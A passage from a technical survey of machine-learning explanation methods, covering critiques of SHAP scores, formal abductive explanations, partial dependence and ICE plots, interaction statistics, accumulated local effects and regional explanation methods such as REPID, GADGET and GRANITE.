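The result also depends on the value function v(S), which in the counterexamples is the model's average output when the features in S are fixed. Replacing this average with a baseline does not seem to help, because Huang and Marques-Silva found the mismatches far more often with baselines in initial experiments.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) attributed the flaws to the value function alone. They proposed setting v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. A feature's Shapley value is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

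For the three-feature classifier above, the new weights are ½, ½ and 0 at (1, 0, 1), and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 at (1, 1, 1). In the four-feature example, feature 1 has weight 0 and the other three have weight 1/3 each. These weights are never negative, so they cannot show when a feature counts against the prediction, as the absence of petechiae did.

They are also hard to compute. Létoffé and colleagues show that computing them is NP-hard even for a restricted class of Boolean circuits whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed efficiently. This means that no efficient general algorithm is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

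As an alternative that takes less computation, they run the standard SHAP software on a modified model, which outputs 1 if an input gets the same prediction as the instance and 0 if not. This reduced the number of mismatches from 43 to 0 across 112 instances in six small decision trees from their earlier counterexamples, all with more than two possible outputs. But for a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, the modification at most swaps the two outputs, so the weights keep their sizes and the three-feature and four-feature examples remain unresolved.

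The same group's newest proposal is in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025). The 2024 function gives no credit to a set of features that rules out most, but not all, of the ways to reverse a prediction. The new function counts how many minimal adversarial examples each set rules out.

In their example, no single change reverses the prediction, but changing any two of the three features can. There is one way to do this with features 1 and 2, four with features 1 and 3, and two with features 2 and 3. The 2024 function gives each feature a weight of 1/3. The new function splits each count equally between the two features involved, giving totals of 2.5, 1.5 and 3 for features 1, 2 and 3. The published scores are these totals divided by 3, the number of contrastive explanations. Feature 3 ranks first because fixing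 it rules out six of the seven ways to reverse the prediction.

The group has therefore moved from rejecting Shapley values to using them with a different value function. Its latest scores measure how much each feature protects the prediction from being reversed, which is narrower than what ordinary SHAP measures.

### The cost of a guarantee

How long a proof takes depends on the type of model. In his 2023 overview, Marques-Silva lists efficient methods for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic models, and methods that work well in practice for random forests and boosted trees. He describes scaling to neural networks as an unsolved problem. The one-pass search needs one proof per feature, so an image with 10,000 pixels would need 10,000 proofs about the whole network. The 2025 scores can be computed efficiently for decision trees, but Huang and colleagues note that the number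 of contrastive explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features.

The proofs are easier if they cover only inputs within a set distance of the instance. Each step is then a standard robustness check, which tests whether a small change to the free features can alter the prediction. The resulting rule is not guaranteed to hold for inputs further away.

A prediction can also have very many abductive explanations, or only long ones. The one-pass search finds a single explanation, and the order of the features determines which. A list of all the explanations may be too long to read. Checking whether a feature occurs in any explanation can be even harder than finding one, although Huang and Marques-Silva point out that this check is efficient for decision trees.

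Explanations can be longer than necessary because the guarantee has to cover implausible inputs. For example, a rule about loan applicants might need an extra condition only to exclude a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. If the user tells the solver that such people do not exist, the rule no longer needs that condition. Adding true facts like this never invalidates a rule, since it only removes possible exceptions, but adding a false one can hide a real exception.

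Another option is to accept a few exceptions. Létoffé and colleagues write the condition for an abductive explanation as a probability. When the explanation's features are fixed and the others vary at random, the prediction must stay the same with probability 1. Lowering that probability to 0.95 gives a probabilistic explanation, which is like an anchor, except that its precision can be calculated exactly for some models.

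This relaxation makes the search harder in one respect, because fixing another feature can now lower the probability that the rule is correct. If all eight inputs of the toy classifier are equally likely, an empty rule predicts "negative" correctly 75% of the time, but fixing "good" as present and "bad" as absent reduces this to 50%. A single pass through the features may therefore miss a shorter rule that meets the threshold.

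## What do partial dependence plots show when features interact?

Rules describe where a prediction stays the same. To see how the output changes with a feature such as age, we can use a partial dependence plot, which draws the change as a curve averaged over the data. To find the curve's height at age 40, we set everyone's age in the dataset to 40, leave their other features unchanged and average the model's outputs. Repeating this for other ages gives the rest of the curve. Jerome Friedman introduced these plots in 2001, and they are still among the most common tools for describing a whole model.

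Let S be the features to plot and C all the others. The partial dependence function is

F_S(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)],

where X_C varies as in the data, regardless of x_S. With N instances, the estimate is

F_S(x_S) ≈ (1/N) Σ f(x_S, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾),

where x_C⁽ⁱ⁾ stands for the other features of instance i. This is the same quantity as v(S) with marginal masking, so the main effects and interactions of functional ANOVA are differences between partial dependence functions. In an additive model, a feature's curve has exactly the shape of that feature's own function. When features interact, the average can hide most of what the model does.

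### A flat curve for an influential feature

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, generated 1,000 instances from the formula

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ × [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise,

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The three features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope of X₂ is −5 when X₃ is negative and +5 otherwise. Each case covers half of the data, so the slopes cancel and the partial dependence of X₂ is zero everywhere. When Goldstein and colleagues trained boosted trees on these instances, the plot for X₂ was indeed nearly flat.

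The formula gives a flat curve for X₃ too. When X₃ crosses zero, the output changes by 10X₂, which averages to zero. Only the curve for X₁ rises, by 0.4 over its range, even though moving X₂ across its range changes every prediction by 10. Someone who looked at all three plots would conclude that only X₁ mattered.

### ICE curves

As a remedy, Goldstein and colleagues proposed plotting a separate curve for each instance, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. In the example, about half of the ICE curves for X₂ rise steeply and the other half fall steeply.

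Parallel ICE curves mean that the feature has no interactions. If a feature doesn't interact, the model has the form g(x_S) + h(x_C), so the curves for two instances a and b have the same shape and differ in height by h(a) − h(b) at every value of the feature. If two curves have different shapes, the feature's effect depends on at least one other feature.

The curves' shapes can be hard to compare when the curves start at very different heights. Centred ICE subtracts from each curve its value at a reference point, usually the lowest or highest value of the feature, so that all the curves meet there. Without interactions, they then coincide everywhere. Derivative ICE plots the slope of each curve, and the standard deviation of the slopes shows where in the feature's range the interactions occur. In the example, the slopes differ mainly where X₃ is between −0.025 and 0.025, because the effect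 of X₂ reverses when X₃ crosses zero.

Goldstein and colleagues used data from a depression trial to model the symptoms of 156 patients after 15 weeks of either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat, which suggests that the choice of treatment makes no difference. But the centred ICE curves showed predicted differences between the treatments of up to 3 points in either direction on the Hamilton depression scale, which is large enough to matter clinically.

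Such differences may come from noise in the training data. To check, Goldstein and colleagues adapted a visual test that resembles a police line-up. They fitted a model in which the treatment had only an additive effect and used it to generate 19 artificial sets of outcomes. They then retrained the original type of model on each set and hid the real ICE plot among the 19 resulting plots. If there were no real interaction, a viewer would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the real plot. For the depression data, the real plot was clearly identifiable. For a model of wine quality, the same test gave only modest evidence that acidity interacted with other features.

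Like a SHAP dependence plot, an ICE plot does not identify which other feature interacts with the one plotted, so the user has to guess one and colour the curves by its value. In the depression data, colouring by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones, but there were 37 features to choose from. The next section covers methods that search for the interacting feature by automatically splitting the curves into groups.

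An interacting feature can also change the shape of the curve, as well as its slope. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) uses a test function that contains 10 sin(πx₁x₂). When x₂ is close to 0, the ICE curve for x₁ is almost flat. When x₂ is 1, the curve rises by 10 as x₁ goes from 0 to ½, then returns to its starting value at x₁ = 1. SHAP dependence plots also show this interaction, but it is harder to see in them that both features have little effect when their values are small.

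### Plotting two features together

If we suspect that two particular features interact, we can set both at once and plot the average output as a surface or heatmap. For X₂ and X₃ in the formula above, the joint partial dependence is as follows.

| | X₂ = −1 | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₃ below 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| X₃ at least 0 | −5 | 0 | 5 |

The table shows both slopes and where the slope changes. Each column averages to 0, so the plot for X₂ alone is flat. The joint plots for the other two pairs, X₁ with X₂ and X₁ with X₃, show only the small effect of X₁, so the user has to choose the right pair.

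Friedman and Popescu proposed a number for finding such pairs, known as the H-statistic. After shifting every partial dependence function so that it averages zero, they calculate

H²ⱼₖ = Σ [Fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) − Fⱼ(xⱼ) − Fₖ(xₖ)]² / Σ Fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)²,

where both sums run over the instances. If the features don't interact, the joint function is the sum of the separate ones and H² is 0. Otherwise, H² is the share of the joint function's variance that the separate functions miss. In the example, it is 1 for X₂ and X₃ and 0 for the other pairs.

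Similar statistics measure whether a feature interacts with any other, and whether three features have a joint interaction beyond their pairwise interactions. Friedman and Popescu suggest testing each feature against all the others first, then pairs, then triples only for features that interact with more than one other feature. They tried this on 5,000 simulated instances with 100 features. The true formula contained one interaction among features 1, 2 and 3, and another between features 4 and 5. They correctly identified both and found no evidence of any others.

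A trained model rarely gives an H of exactly zero, so the user needs to know what value to expect without interactions. Friedman and Popescu estimate this by fitting an additive model, shuffling its errors among the instances and adding them to its predictions. They train the full model on these artificial outcomes, calculate H again, and repeat the process several times. An interaction is credible only if the original H is well above the values from the artificial outcomes.

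### When a high H is misleading

*Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, 2021) describes several weaknesses of the H-statistic, including that its denominator can be very small. For X₁ and X₂ in the example, the joint function is 0.2x₁, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Suppose imperfect training adds a spurious interaction with a standard deviation of 0.1. This is only about 3% of the standard deviation of the model's output, but it raises H² from 0 to 0.43.

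Inglis and colleagues therefore drop the denominator and report the square root of the average numerator, which is in the same units as the output. By this measure, the spurious interaction scores 0.1, and the real one between X₂ and X₃ scores 2.9.

Correlated features cause a different problem. If two features are nearly equal throughout the data, a model can represent an effect of x₁² almost as well by x₁x₂, so an interaction in the model may not reflect one in the world. Inglis and colleagues trained a random forest on data from US colleges to predict how many new students enrol. H was high for every pair among applications, acceptances and full-time undergraduates. These features are highly correlated, and the joint plots showed little sign of interaction, so the researchers thought the high values were probably spurious.

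They recommend using H to decide which plots to look at. Their software draws a heatmap or network of H for all feature pairs, then arranges the joint plots for the strongest pairs in a compact zigzag. In a model of cervical cancer risk, this revealed a pair with a moderately high H but a flat joint plot.

### When two dimensions are not enough

Two-feature plots can miss interactions, just as one-feature plots can. One example is the model x₁x₂x₃, in which each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The average output is x₁ × E[X₂X₃] = 0 when x₁ is fixed, and x₁x₂ × E[X₃] = 0 when x₁ and x₂ are fixed. By symmetry, all three one-feature plots and all three two-feature plots are flat, even though changing the sign of any one feature reverses the sign of the output.

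The ICE curves do show that the partial dependence plots miss something, because half of the curves rise by 2 as x₁ goes from −1 to 1 and the other half fall by 2. Colouring the curves by x₂ or by x₃ doesn't separate the two groups, since each colour contains equal numbers of rising and falling curves. A user would have to colour them by the product x₂x₃.

The H-statistic for each pair is undefined (0/0). The statistic for one feature against all the others is 1 for every feature, which shows that interactions exist. However, a user who tests triples only after finding interacting pairs would miss the three-way interaction. When each feature interacts strongly with the rest but every pair interacts weakly, that is a reason to test for higher-order interactions.

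The interaction cancels exactly only when x₃ is 1 and −1 equally often. If x₃ were 1 in 60% of the data, its average would be 0.2, and the joint plot for the other two features would show 0.2x₁x₂. The interaction would be visible, but at a fifth of the strength it has in any single instance.

### The cost of more dimensions

Plotting three features together would solve the problem in this example, but each added dimension multiplies the computation required. The table is for 20 values per feature, 1,000 instances and 30 features.

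| Features plotted together | Model calls per plot | Number of plots | Model calls for all plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 30 | 600,000 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 435 | 174 million |
| 3 | 8 million | 4,060 | 32.5 billion |

At 10,000 predictions per second, these calculations take one minute, about five hours and about 38 days. The H-statistic is also slow to compute. With 1,000 instances, evaluating the joint function at every instance takes a million model calls for each pair of features.

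Much faster calculations are possible for models made of decision trees. *Woodelf++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) tested a fraud-detection model with 100 trees on about 472,000 rows and 397 features. Its program calculated the joint partial dependence of every pair of features, at five values per feature, in 19 seconds, compared with the paper's estimate of 35 days for scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library. The program also calculated the interactions of every order for every row in under five minutes.

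The program does this by treating each path from the top of a tree to a prediction separately. The trees were at most six levels deep, so no path or interaction could involve more than six features. This method can't be used on a neural network, or on any model that the user can only query.

The choice of grid values also matters. Wettenstein and colleagues describe a model of television audiences with a sharp peak between 11:30 and 13:00, which a plot computed only at 6:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00 would miss. A tree model's output can change only at the thresholds in its trees, so Wettenstein and colleagues use those thresholds as the grid. For one feature, 66 thresholds gave the exact curve, while 100 evenly spaced values missed some jumps.

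Even if computation were unlimited, someone would still have to read the results. The fraud model has 78,606 pairs of features, and a plot of three features needs either a series of heatmaps or some other way to show the third.

### Implausible combinations

Like other calculations with marginal masking, partial dependence includes combinations of feature values that never occur. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) gives the example of a bicycle-rental model whose features include month and season. Setting the month to July for every row creates July days in winter. The paper also cites Xin and colleagues, who showed that a model can be manipulated so that its partial dependence plots hide discrimination.

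Current clinical guidance in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) is to avoid partial dependence when features are highly correlated, and otherwise to add ICE curves or a two-feature plot. ICE curves can help detect extrapolation if each has a dot at the instance's actual value. In the wine model, the curves for wines with little alcohol turned upwards at high pH, but there were no dots in that part of the plot. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the model was extrapolating from wines with more alcohol.

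Averaging only over instances that actually have a value close to the chosen one has its own problem. This is conditional masking, which mixes in the effects of correlated features, as in the earlier example of x₁ + x₂.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoids both problems by averaging changes in the output instead of the output itself. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) defines the curve for one feature as follows.

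1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain equal numbers of instances.
2. For each instance, move the feature from the lower end of its interval to the upper end, keep the other features fixed, and record the change in the output.
3. Average these changes within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest.
5. Shift the curve so that it averages zero over the data.

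Every altered input stays close to a real instance. For x₁ + x₂, x₂ cancels out in step 2, so the curve for x₁ has the correct slope of 1 whatever the correlation between the two features.

Apley tested this on 200 instances close to the line x₂ = x₁, with the outcome x₁ + x₂². For a decision tree, the partial dependence curves were badly wrong because they relied on the tree's outputs far from the line. The ALE curves were close to the true effects. Apley then trained neural networks on 50 similar datasets with some noise in the outcome. ALE was accurate every time, while partial dependence was often too inaccurate to be useful.

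ALE also takes little compute, since each feature needs only two model calls per instance, however many intervals there are. But interactions can still cancel out. In the example by Goldstein and colleagues, the changes for X₂ are positive for half of the instances and negative for the rest, so its ALE curve is flat too.

### ALE for two features

The second-order version measures how much one feature's effect changes when the other feature moves. Apley divides the plane of the two features into rectangular cells. For each instance in a cell, let a and a′ be the cell's lower and upper limits for feature 1, and b and b′ those for feature 2. The calculation uses the model's output at the four corners, with all other features fixed:

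[f(a′, b′) − f(a, b′)] − [f(a′, b) − f(a, b)].

This is zero if the two features don't interact. Averaging it within each cell, adding up the cells from the lower left corner and subtracting both main effects isolates the interaction. For X₂ and X₃ in the example, the result is −5x₂ when x₃ is negative and 5x₂ otherwise, the same as with partial dependence.

The calculation takes four model calls per instance. For 1,000 instances, that is 4,000 calls, compared with 400,000 for a joint partial dependence plot on a 20 × 20 grid. But a grid of that size has 400 cells, so each cell contains 2.5 instances on average and many may be empty, especially when the features are correlated. The user has to choose a coarser grid or accept gaps in the plot.

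Second-order ALE plots are also easy to misread, because they leave out the main effects. Apley trained boosted trees on census data for 30,162 people to predict whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. In the ALE plot for age and weekly working hours, going from 35 to 80 hours lowered the value by 0.5 for people aged 75 and raised it by 0.3 for people aged 25. With the main effect of working hours added, the same increase in hours raises the predicted log-odds of a high income at both ages, by about 0.6 at 75 and about 1.4 at 25.

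When features both interact and are correlated, even their main effects are debatable. For the function x₁x₂ with standard normal features and correlation ρ, partial dependence gives each feature a main effect of zero, while ALE gives x₁ a curve proportional to ρ(x₁² − 1). When the correlation is positive, the ALE curve falls and then rises because the function's slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which tends to have the same sign as x₁. Apley considers neither answer clearly better and advises against interpreting main effects alone when there is a strong interaction.

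### Finding the partner from the slopes

Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAILS* that second-order ALE plots are hard to read and require the user to already know which pair of features to plot. Their method starts from the individual changes in step 2 of ALE. Within a narrow interval of a feature, these changes can differ only because of the feature's interactions. SAILS therefore fits an additive model that predicts the changes from the other features. Those that help predict the changes probably interact with the first feature.

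For X₂ in the example, the changes correspond to slopes of −5 and 5. An additive model would show a jump at X₃ = 0 and no effect of X₁, which identifies X₃ as the interaction partner and reveals the form of the interaction. SAILS also checks whether the interaction has a simple form that a single curve can represent, such as a product of two functions.

The method is reliable mainly for interactions between two features. For x₁x₂x₃, the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂x₃, which an additive model of x₂ and x₃ cannot capture at all. Heiß and colleagues recommend checking how well the additive model fits, because a poor fit may indicate higher-order interactions. They also report that strong correlations between features limit the method.

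### Higher orders for one instance

FINCH displays interactions among any number of features by restricting the explanation to one instance. In the bicycle-rental example, the user begins with a plot of average predicted rentals by hour, which peaks at rush hour. If the instance is a weekend day in winter, the user can add "weekend". FINCH recalculates the curve from weekend rows only, and a single afternoon peak replaces the rush-hour peaks. Adding "winter" restricts the data further. Each step needs only one new curve, however many features the user has already added.

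FINCH never alters an instance, so it needs only one prediction per row and avoids impossible combinations of feature values. Few rows match exactly on several numerical features, so it selects rows by their similarity to the instance on the chosen features. It includes the most similar 5% of the data (at least 50 rows), plus any other rows that are almost identical. The user can check how similar the selected rows are and compare the model's predictions with the actual outcomes. For 30-year-old women on the Titanic, this comparison showed that the model underestimated their chances of survival.

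An optional view in FINCH separates the main effect of each added feature, which moves the whole curve up or down, from its interaction, which changes the curve's shape. This separation can mislead when features are correlated. Suppose a model predicts x₁ + x₂, where both features are standard normal and their correlation is 0.8. Across all the data, the average prediction rises by 1.8 for each unit of x₁, because x₂ also rises by 0.8 on average. Among rows with nearly the same x₂, the average prediction rises by only 1. FINCH would show this change of slope as an interaction, although the model has none.

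FINCH ranks candidate features by how strongly they interact with the features already in the plot, to help users choose which one to add next. This ranking would not help with x₁x₂x₃. If the user starts with x₁, adding only x₂ or only x₃ leaves the curve flat, so neither would stand out. The interaction appears only after the user has added both.

Kleinau and colleagues evaluated FINCH with five machine-learning experts, who followed a tutorial and then used the tool on their own to answer questions about a diabetes model. They gave it 82 out of 100 on a standard usability scale and agreed that it helped them understand the model. They quickly understood how restricting the data changed the curve, though some needed help once there were several features. All five struggled with the view that separates main effects from interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it. The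 study collected only ratings and comments and didn't compare FINCH with another tool, so it doesn't establish whether FINCH helps people predict a model's behavior better than simpler plots do.

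## Can the input space be split into regions where simple explanations hold?

Regional explanations use a few conditions to define a part of the input space, then describe the model inside it with a list of weights or a set of one-feature curves. They combine ideas from anchors and partial dependence plots. An anchor specifies where it applies, but it gives a single prediction for everything it covers. A partial dependence plot shows how the output changes with a feature, but it averages over instances in which the feature has different effects.

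For the toy sentiment score, g − b + 2nb − 2ng, it is enough to split texts by whether they contain "not". The score is g − b in texts without "not" and b − g in texts with it. Both formulas are additive, so "good" always raises the score by 1 in the first group and lowers it by 1 in the second.

### A model that switches between two formulas

Amoukou and Brunel use a similar model to show what goes wrong when Shapley values cover the whole input space at once. It has six independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1:

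f(x) = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0.

Feature 5 has no effect anywhere. For an instance with x₁ = x₂ = 0.2, x₃ = x₄ = 0.8 and a negative x₆, the output is 0.4, and changing x₃ or x₄ would not affect it.

In the Shapley value calculation, feature 1's contribution depends on whether it is added before or after feature 6. If it is added before, the sign of x₆ is still unknown, so x₁ counts with probability ½ and the average output rises by x₁/2. If it is added after, x₁ certainly counts and the output rises by x₁. For feature 3, the corresponding amounts are x₃/2 and 0.

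| | Active feature (1 or 2) | Inactive feature (3 or 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Added before feature 6 | ½ × 0.2 = 0.10 | ½ × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Added after feature 6 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The inactive features get larger weights than the active ones, so a reader who wants to know which features the model is using for this instance will pick the wrong ones. The weights do make sense as a division of the prediction. Feature 6 gets −0.30, which brings the total to 0.4, the output minus its average of zero. The high values of x₃ and x₄ would lead us to expect a high output, and learning that x₆ is negative removes that expectation.

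Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version for models that divide the input space into boxes, with one range per feature, and apply a separate linear formula in each box. The features must be independent. For a feature i that does not help to define any box, their result simplifies to

φᵢ = (xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) × Σₖ aᵢₖ cₖ,

where aᵢₖ is the feature's coefficient in box k. The number cₖ is the probability that an input falls in box k when the features added before i have the instance's values and the others are random, averaged over all orders. In the example, it is ¾ for the instance's own box and ¼ for the other one. The Shapley value therefore blends the coefficients from all the boxes, including those that have nothing to do with the instance. For features that help to define the boxes, the formula has a further term, because their values also make some boxes more likely than others.

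Amoukou and Brunel describe this as giving importance to irrelevant features, but the theorem shows it only for features that are inactive in the instance's own box. A feature that the model never uses, such as feature 5, has a coefficient of zero in every box and does not help define any box, so its weight is zero.

The remedy is to calculate the weights using only inputs from the same region. Where x₆ ≤ 0, the model is x₁ + x₂, so features 1 and 2 get weights of 0.2 each and all the others get 0. We know where to divide the input space in this example, but for a trained model, a method has to find the regions.

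### Grouping the ICE curves

*VINE* (Britton, 2019) presents regional explanations as exceptions to a global one. For example, bike rentals might rise with temperature overall, but temperature might matter less on weekdays. VINE searches for such exceptions among ICE curves.

1. Group a feature's ICE curves so that the curves in each group have similar slopes.
2. For each group, find the single condition that best separates its instances from all the others.
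3. Merge groups whose conditions use the same feature in the same direction, with thresholds that differ by no more than 5% of the feature's range.
4. Plot the average curve of each group beside the partial dependence curve, and show the group's condition.

VINE forms the groups before it looks for conditions, so there may be no simple condition that fits a group well. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) add in *REPID* that the conditions can overlap and that the user has to choose the number of groups. In their example, VINE separated the curves well when it started with two groups. When it started with five, merging left three groups, two of which still mixed curves with clearly different slopes.

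REPID finds groups and conditions together by growing a decision tree. It first subtracts each ICE curve's own average, so that curves differ only in shape. Then, for every condition on the other features, it adds up the squared distances between the curves and their group's average curve. It keeps the condition with the smallest total and repeats the search inside each group. Centring removes every part of the output that does not involve the plotted feature, so the remaining distances come only from that feature's interactions.

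The test formula was

0.2x₁ − 8x₂ + 8x₂ × [x₁ > 0] + 16x₂ × [x₃ = 0],

where x₃ is either 0 or 1. The slope of x₂ takes four values.

| | x₁ ≤ 0 | x₁ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ = 0 | 8 | 16 |
| x₃ = 1 | −8 | 0 |

Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest on 500 noisy instances and applied REPID to the curves for x₂. Splitting on x₃ removed 83.5% of the total squared distance, and splitting both halves on x₁ removed another 14%. With 2.5% remaining, a typical curve was about a sixth as far from its group's average as it had been from the overall average.

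The result was less complete on real data. For a model of survival on the Titanic, REPID divided the curves for age mainly by sex, passenger class and fare, which removed 64% of the squared distance and left the rest within the groups. Predicted survival for men in the middle and lower classes fell steeply from infancy until somewhere between ages 20 and 30, while for women in the upper and middle classes it was high at every age.

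### One set of regions for several features

REPID grows a separate tree for each feature, so a user who wants to understand ten features may have to learn ten sets of regions. GADGET, the method in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, adds up the squared distances for all the features of interest before it chooses a split, so it grows a single tree, with one curve per feature in each region.

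GADGET can also use other measures of a feature's effect, such as Shapley values or the small changes in output that ALE averages. For each instance, the measure must consist only of the feature's main effect and its interactions, with no terms that involve only other features. ICE curves meet this requirement once they are centred. If the tree can split on every feature involved in an interaction, enough splits will in theory reduce the total distance to zero. The joint effect of the features in each region is then a sum of one-feature curves.

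Shapley values need extra care because a feature's share of an interaction shrinks as more features take part. One experiment used a formula in which the slope of x₁ depended on up to three other features. When GADGET calculated the Shapley values once for the whole dataset, it continued past the first split in only about 10% of runs. When it recalculated them within each new region, it did so in 87% of runs, about as often as with ICE curves or ALE. Recalculation helps because every correct split turns part of a higher-order interaction into a lower-order one, but it takes much more computing time.

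Trained models also contain small accidental interactions, and GADGET may split on these. The same paper therefore proposes a preliminary check called PINT:

1. Shuffle the outcomes among the instances, which breaks their connection with the features but keeps the correlations between features.
2. Retrain the model on the shuffled data and measure how much each feature's curves vary in shape.
3. Repeat this, for example 100 times.
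4. Keep a feature only if its curves in the original model vary more than in 95% of the retrained ones.

The researchers tested PINT on the formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂, where x₃ was almost a copy of x₂, and added a fourth feature that had no effect. Without PINT, GADGET split on x₃ and sometimes on the fourth feature, as well as on x₁ and x₂. Adding PINT limited the splits to x₁ and x₂ and made the trees smaller.

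PINT does not guarantee a false-positive rate of 5%. Shuffling the outcomes removes the main effects as well as the interactions, so the retrained models have no real effects to learn. If two features are strongly dependent, a model may learn a false interaction more easily from the real data than from the shuffled data, which can raise the false-positive rate above 5%.

### Regions where explanation methods agree

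In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) started instead from the problem that explanation methods often contradict each other. They compared partial dependence, Shapley values and permutation importance, which measures how much the output changes when we replace a feature's value with random values from the data.

For the earlier example of 3x₁x₂, with x₂ equal to 1 or −1, the three methods give feature 1 different effects.

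| Method | Whole input space | Region with x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 3x₁ |
| Shapley value | 1.5x₁x₂ | 3x₁ |
| Permutation importance, before squaring and averaging | 3x₁x₂ | 3x₁ |

Partial dependence leaves out the interaction, the Shapley value includes half of it, and permutation importance includes all of it. All three agree in an additive model, so disagreement between them is evidence of an interaction. Laberge and colleagues use this to build FD-Trees (for "functional decomposition"), which split the data where doing so most reduces the disagreement.

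Splitting the input space makes the weights disagree by less even if the regions are random, because the model's output varies less in a small region and all the weights get smaller. Laberge and colleagues therefore compared FD-Trees with random trees and with ordinary regression trees fitted to the model's output, using 60 models trained on six datasets. The regression trees produced the smallest weights, but FD-Trees reduced the disagreement more than either alternative, so choosing splits by interaction does more than shrink the weights.

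One of their results shows why a feature's weight can differ between instances in a real dataset. In random forests trained on the adult-income data, every FD-Tree first separated married people from unmarried ones. Among older people, age had a negative weight for those who were married and a positive weight for those who were not. A plot for the whole dataset shows both signs at the same age, but the tree also shows that marital status separates them.

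### The general framework

In GRANITE, Herbinger and colleagues treat all of these tree and clustering methods as versions of one procedure. The user chooses two explanations, φ and ψ, that differ in only one respect. GRANITE then looks for regions Ω₁, Ω₂, … that minimise

Σₖ E[ Σᵢ ℓ(φᵢ(x) − ψᵢ(x)) ],

where the expectation is over instances x in region Ωₖ, i runs over the features, and ℓ is, for example, the square or the absolute value. Both explanations use only instances from the region when they average over absent features.

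If two explanation methods φ and ψ use the same masking but treat interactions differently, their difference for feature i is a weighted sum of the pure interactions that contain i. Choosing regions that minimise this difference therefore reduces the interactions within them. VINE and REPID compare ICE curves with partial dependence, while GADGET and FD-Trees can also compare Shapley values with partial dependence.

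The user can instead choose two explanations that differ only in their masking, which produces regions where correlations matter less. Suppose a model contains x₃ + 2x₄, and x₄ tends to be higher when x₃ is 1 than when it is −1. Conditional masking then credits feature 4 with part of the effect of x₃, while marginal masking does not. After a split on x₃, the two kinds of masking agree because x₃ is constant within each region.

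For interactions, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw a sample of N instances. For each feature, combine every instance's value of it with every other instance's remaining features, and store the model's outputs.
2. Try up to 40 thresholds for each feature. For each threshold, calculate both explanations on either side from the stored outputs, and add up the disagreement.
3. Make the split that leaves the least disagreement.
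4. Repeat inside each region until the tree reaches its maximum depth or the regions would contain fewer than 20 instances.
5. Undo splits that bring too little improvement to justify another region.

Only the first step queries the model, so trying many splits is cheap.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bike rentals. They learned the regions on training data and measured the disagreement on test data, as a percentage of the disagreement without splits. The table gives the results for boosted trees. Splitting the input space to depth 1 gives two regions, while depths 2 and 3 allow up to four and eight.

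| Explanations compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curves and partial dependence | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Feature importance with and without interactions | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Conditional and marginal one-feature plots | 36% | 16% | 11% |

For ICE curves and partial dependence, the results for a neural network and a random forest were within a few percentage points of these. Random regions would also produce part of the improvement, for the reason Laberge and colleagues identified. Still, eight regions are few enough to read, and in this case one-feature curves within them describe the model's predictions for individual hours much better than a single set of curves does.

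In an example with three regions, the tree split first on whether it was a working day, then on the hour. After these splits, the effect of temperature still depended on the hour. Further splits could have reduced this dependence, but Herbinger and colleagues instead set GRANITE to ignore interactions between two features and remove only those among three or more. A single split on working days was then enough, and each region had a heatmap of hour and temperature. Temperature mattered most at commuting times on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

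### R-LOCO

Amoukou and Brunel's own method, R-LOCO, groups instances by which features the model needs to predict them. The name stands for "regional leave out covariates", where covariates are features.

1. Train one model with all the features and one more for each feature, with that feature left out.
2. For each instance, record how much worse the prediction is without each feature. With six features, every instance now has six importance scores.
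3. Group instances with similar scores, using a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Average the scores in each group. These averages are the explanation for every instance in the group.
5. Assign a new instance to the group whose members are closest to it in the input space.

R-LOCO needs only a table of inputs and outputs, so it also works when the user cannot query the model. It does not give explicit conditions for membership in its groups, but one can train a decision tree to describe them. For the switching model, that tree correctly split first on the sign of x₆.

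Amoukou and Brunel also prove that if a group lies entirely inside one box, its scores depend only on the formula for that box. If some members are outside the box, the error is proportional to their share of the group. The proof covers features that do not define the boxes, and the result does not hold for feature 6. Without feature 6, the model must predict the average of the two formulas, so half of feature 6's importance where x₆ ≤ 0 comes from x₃ and x₄.

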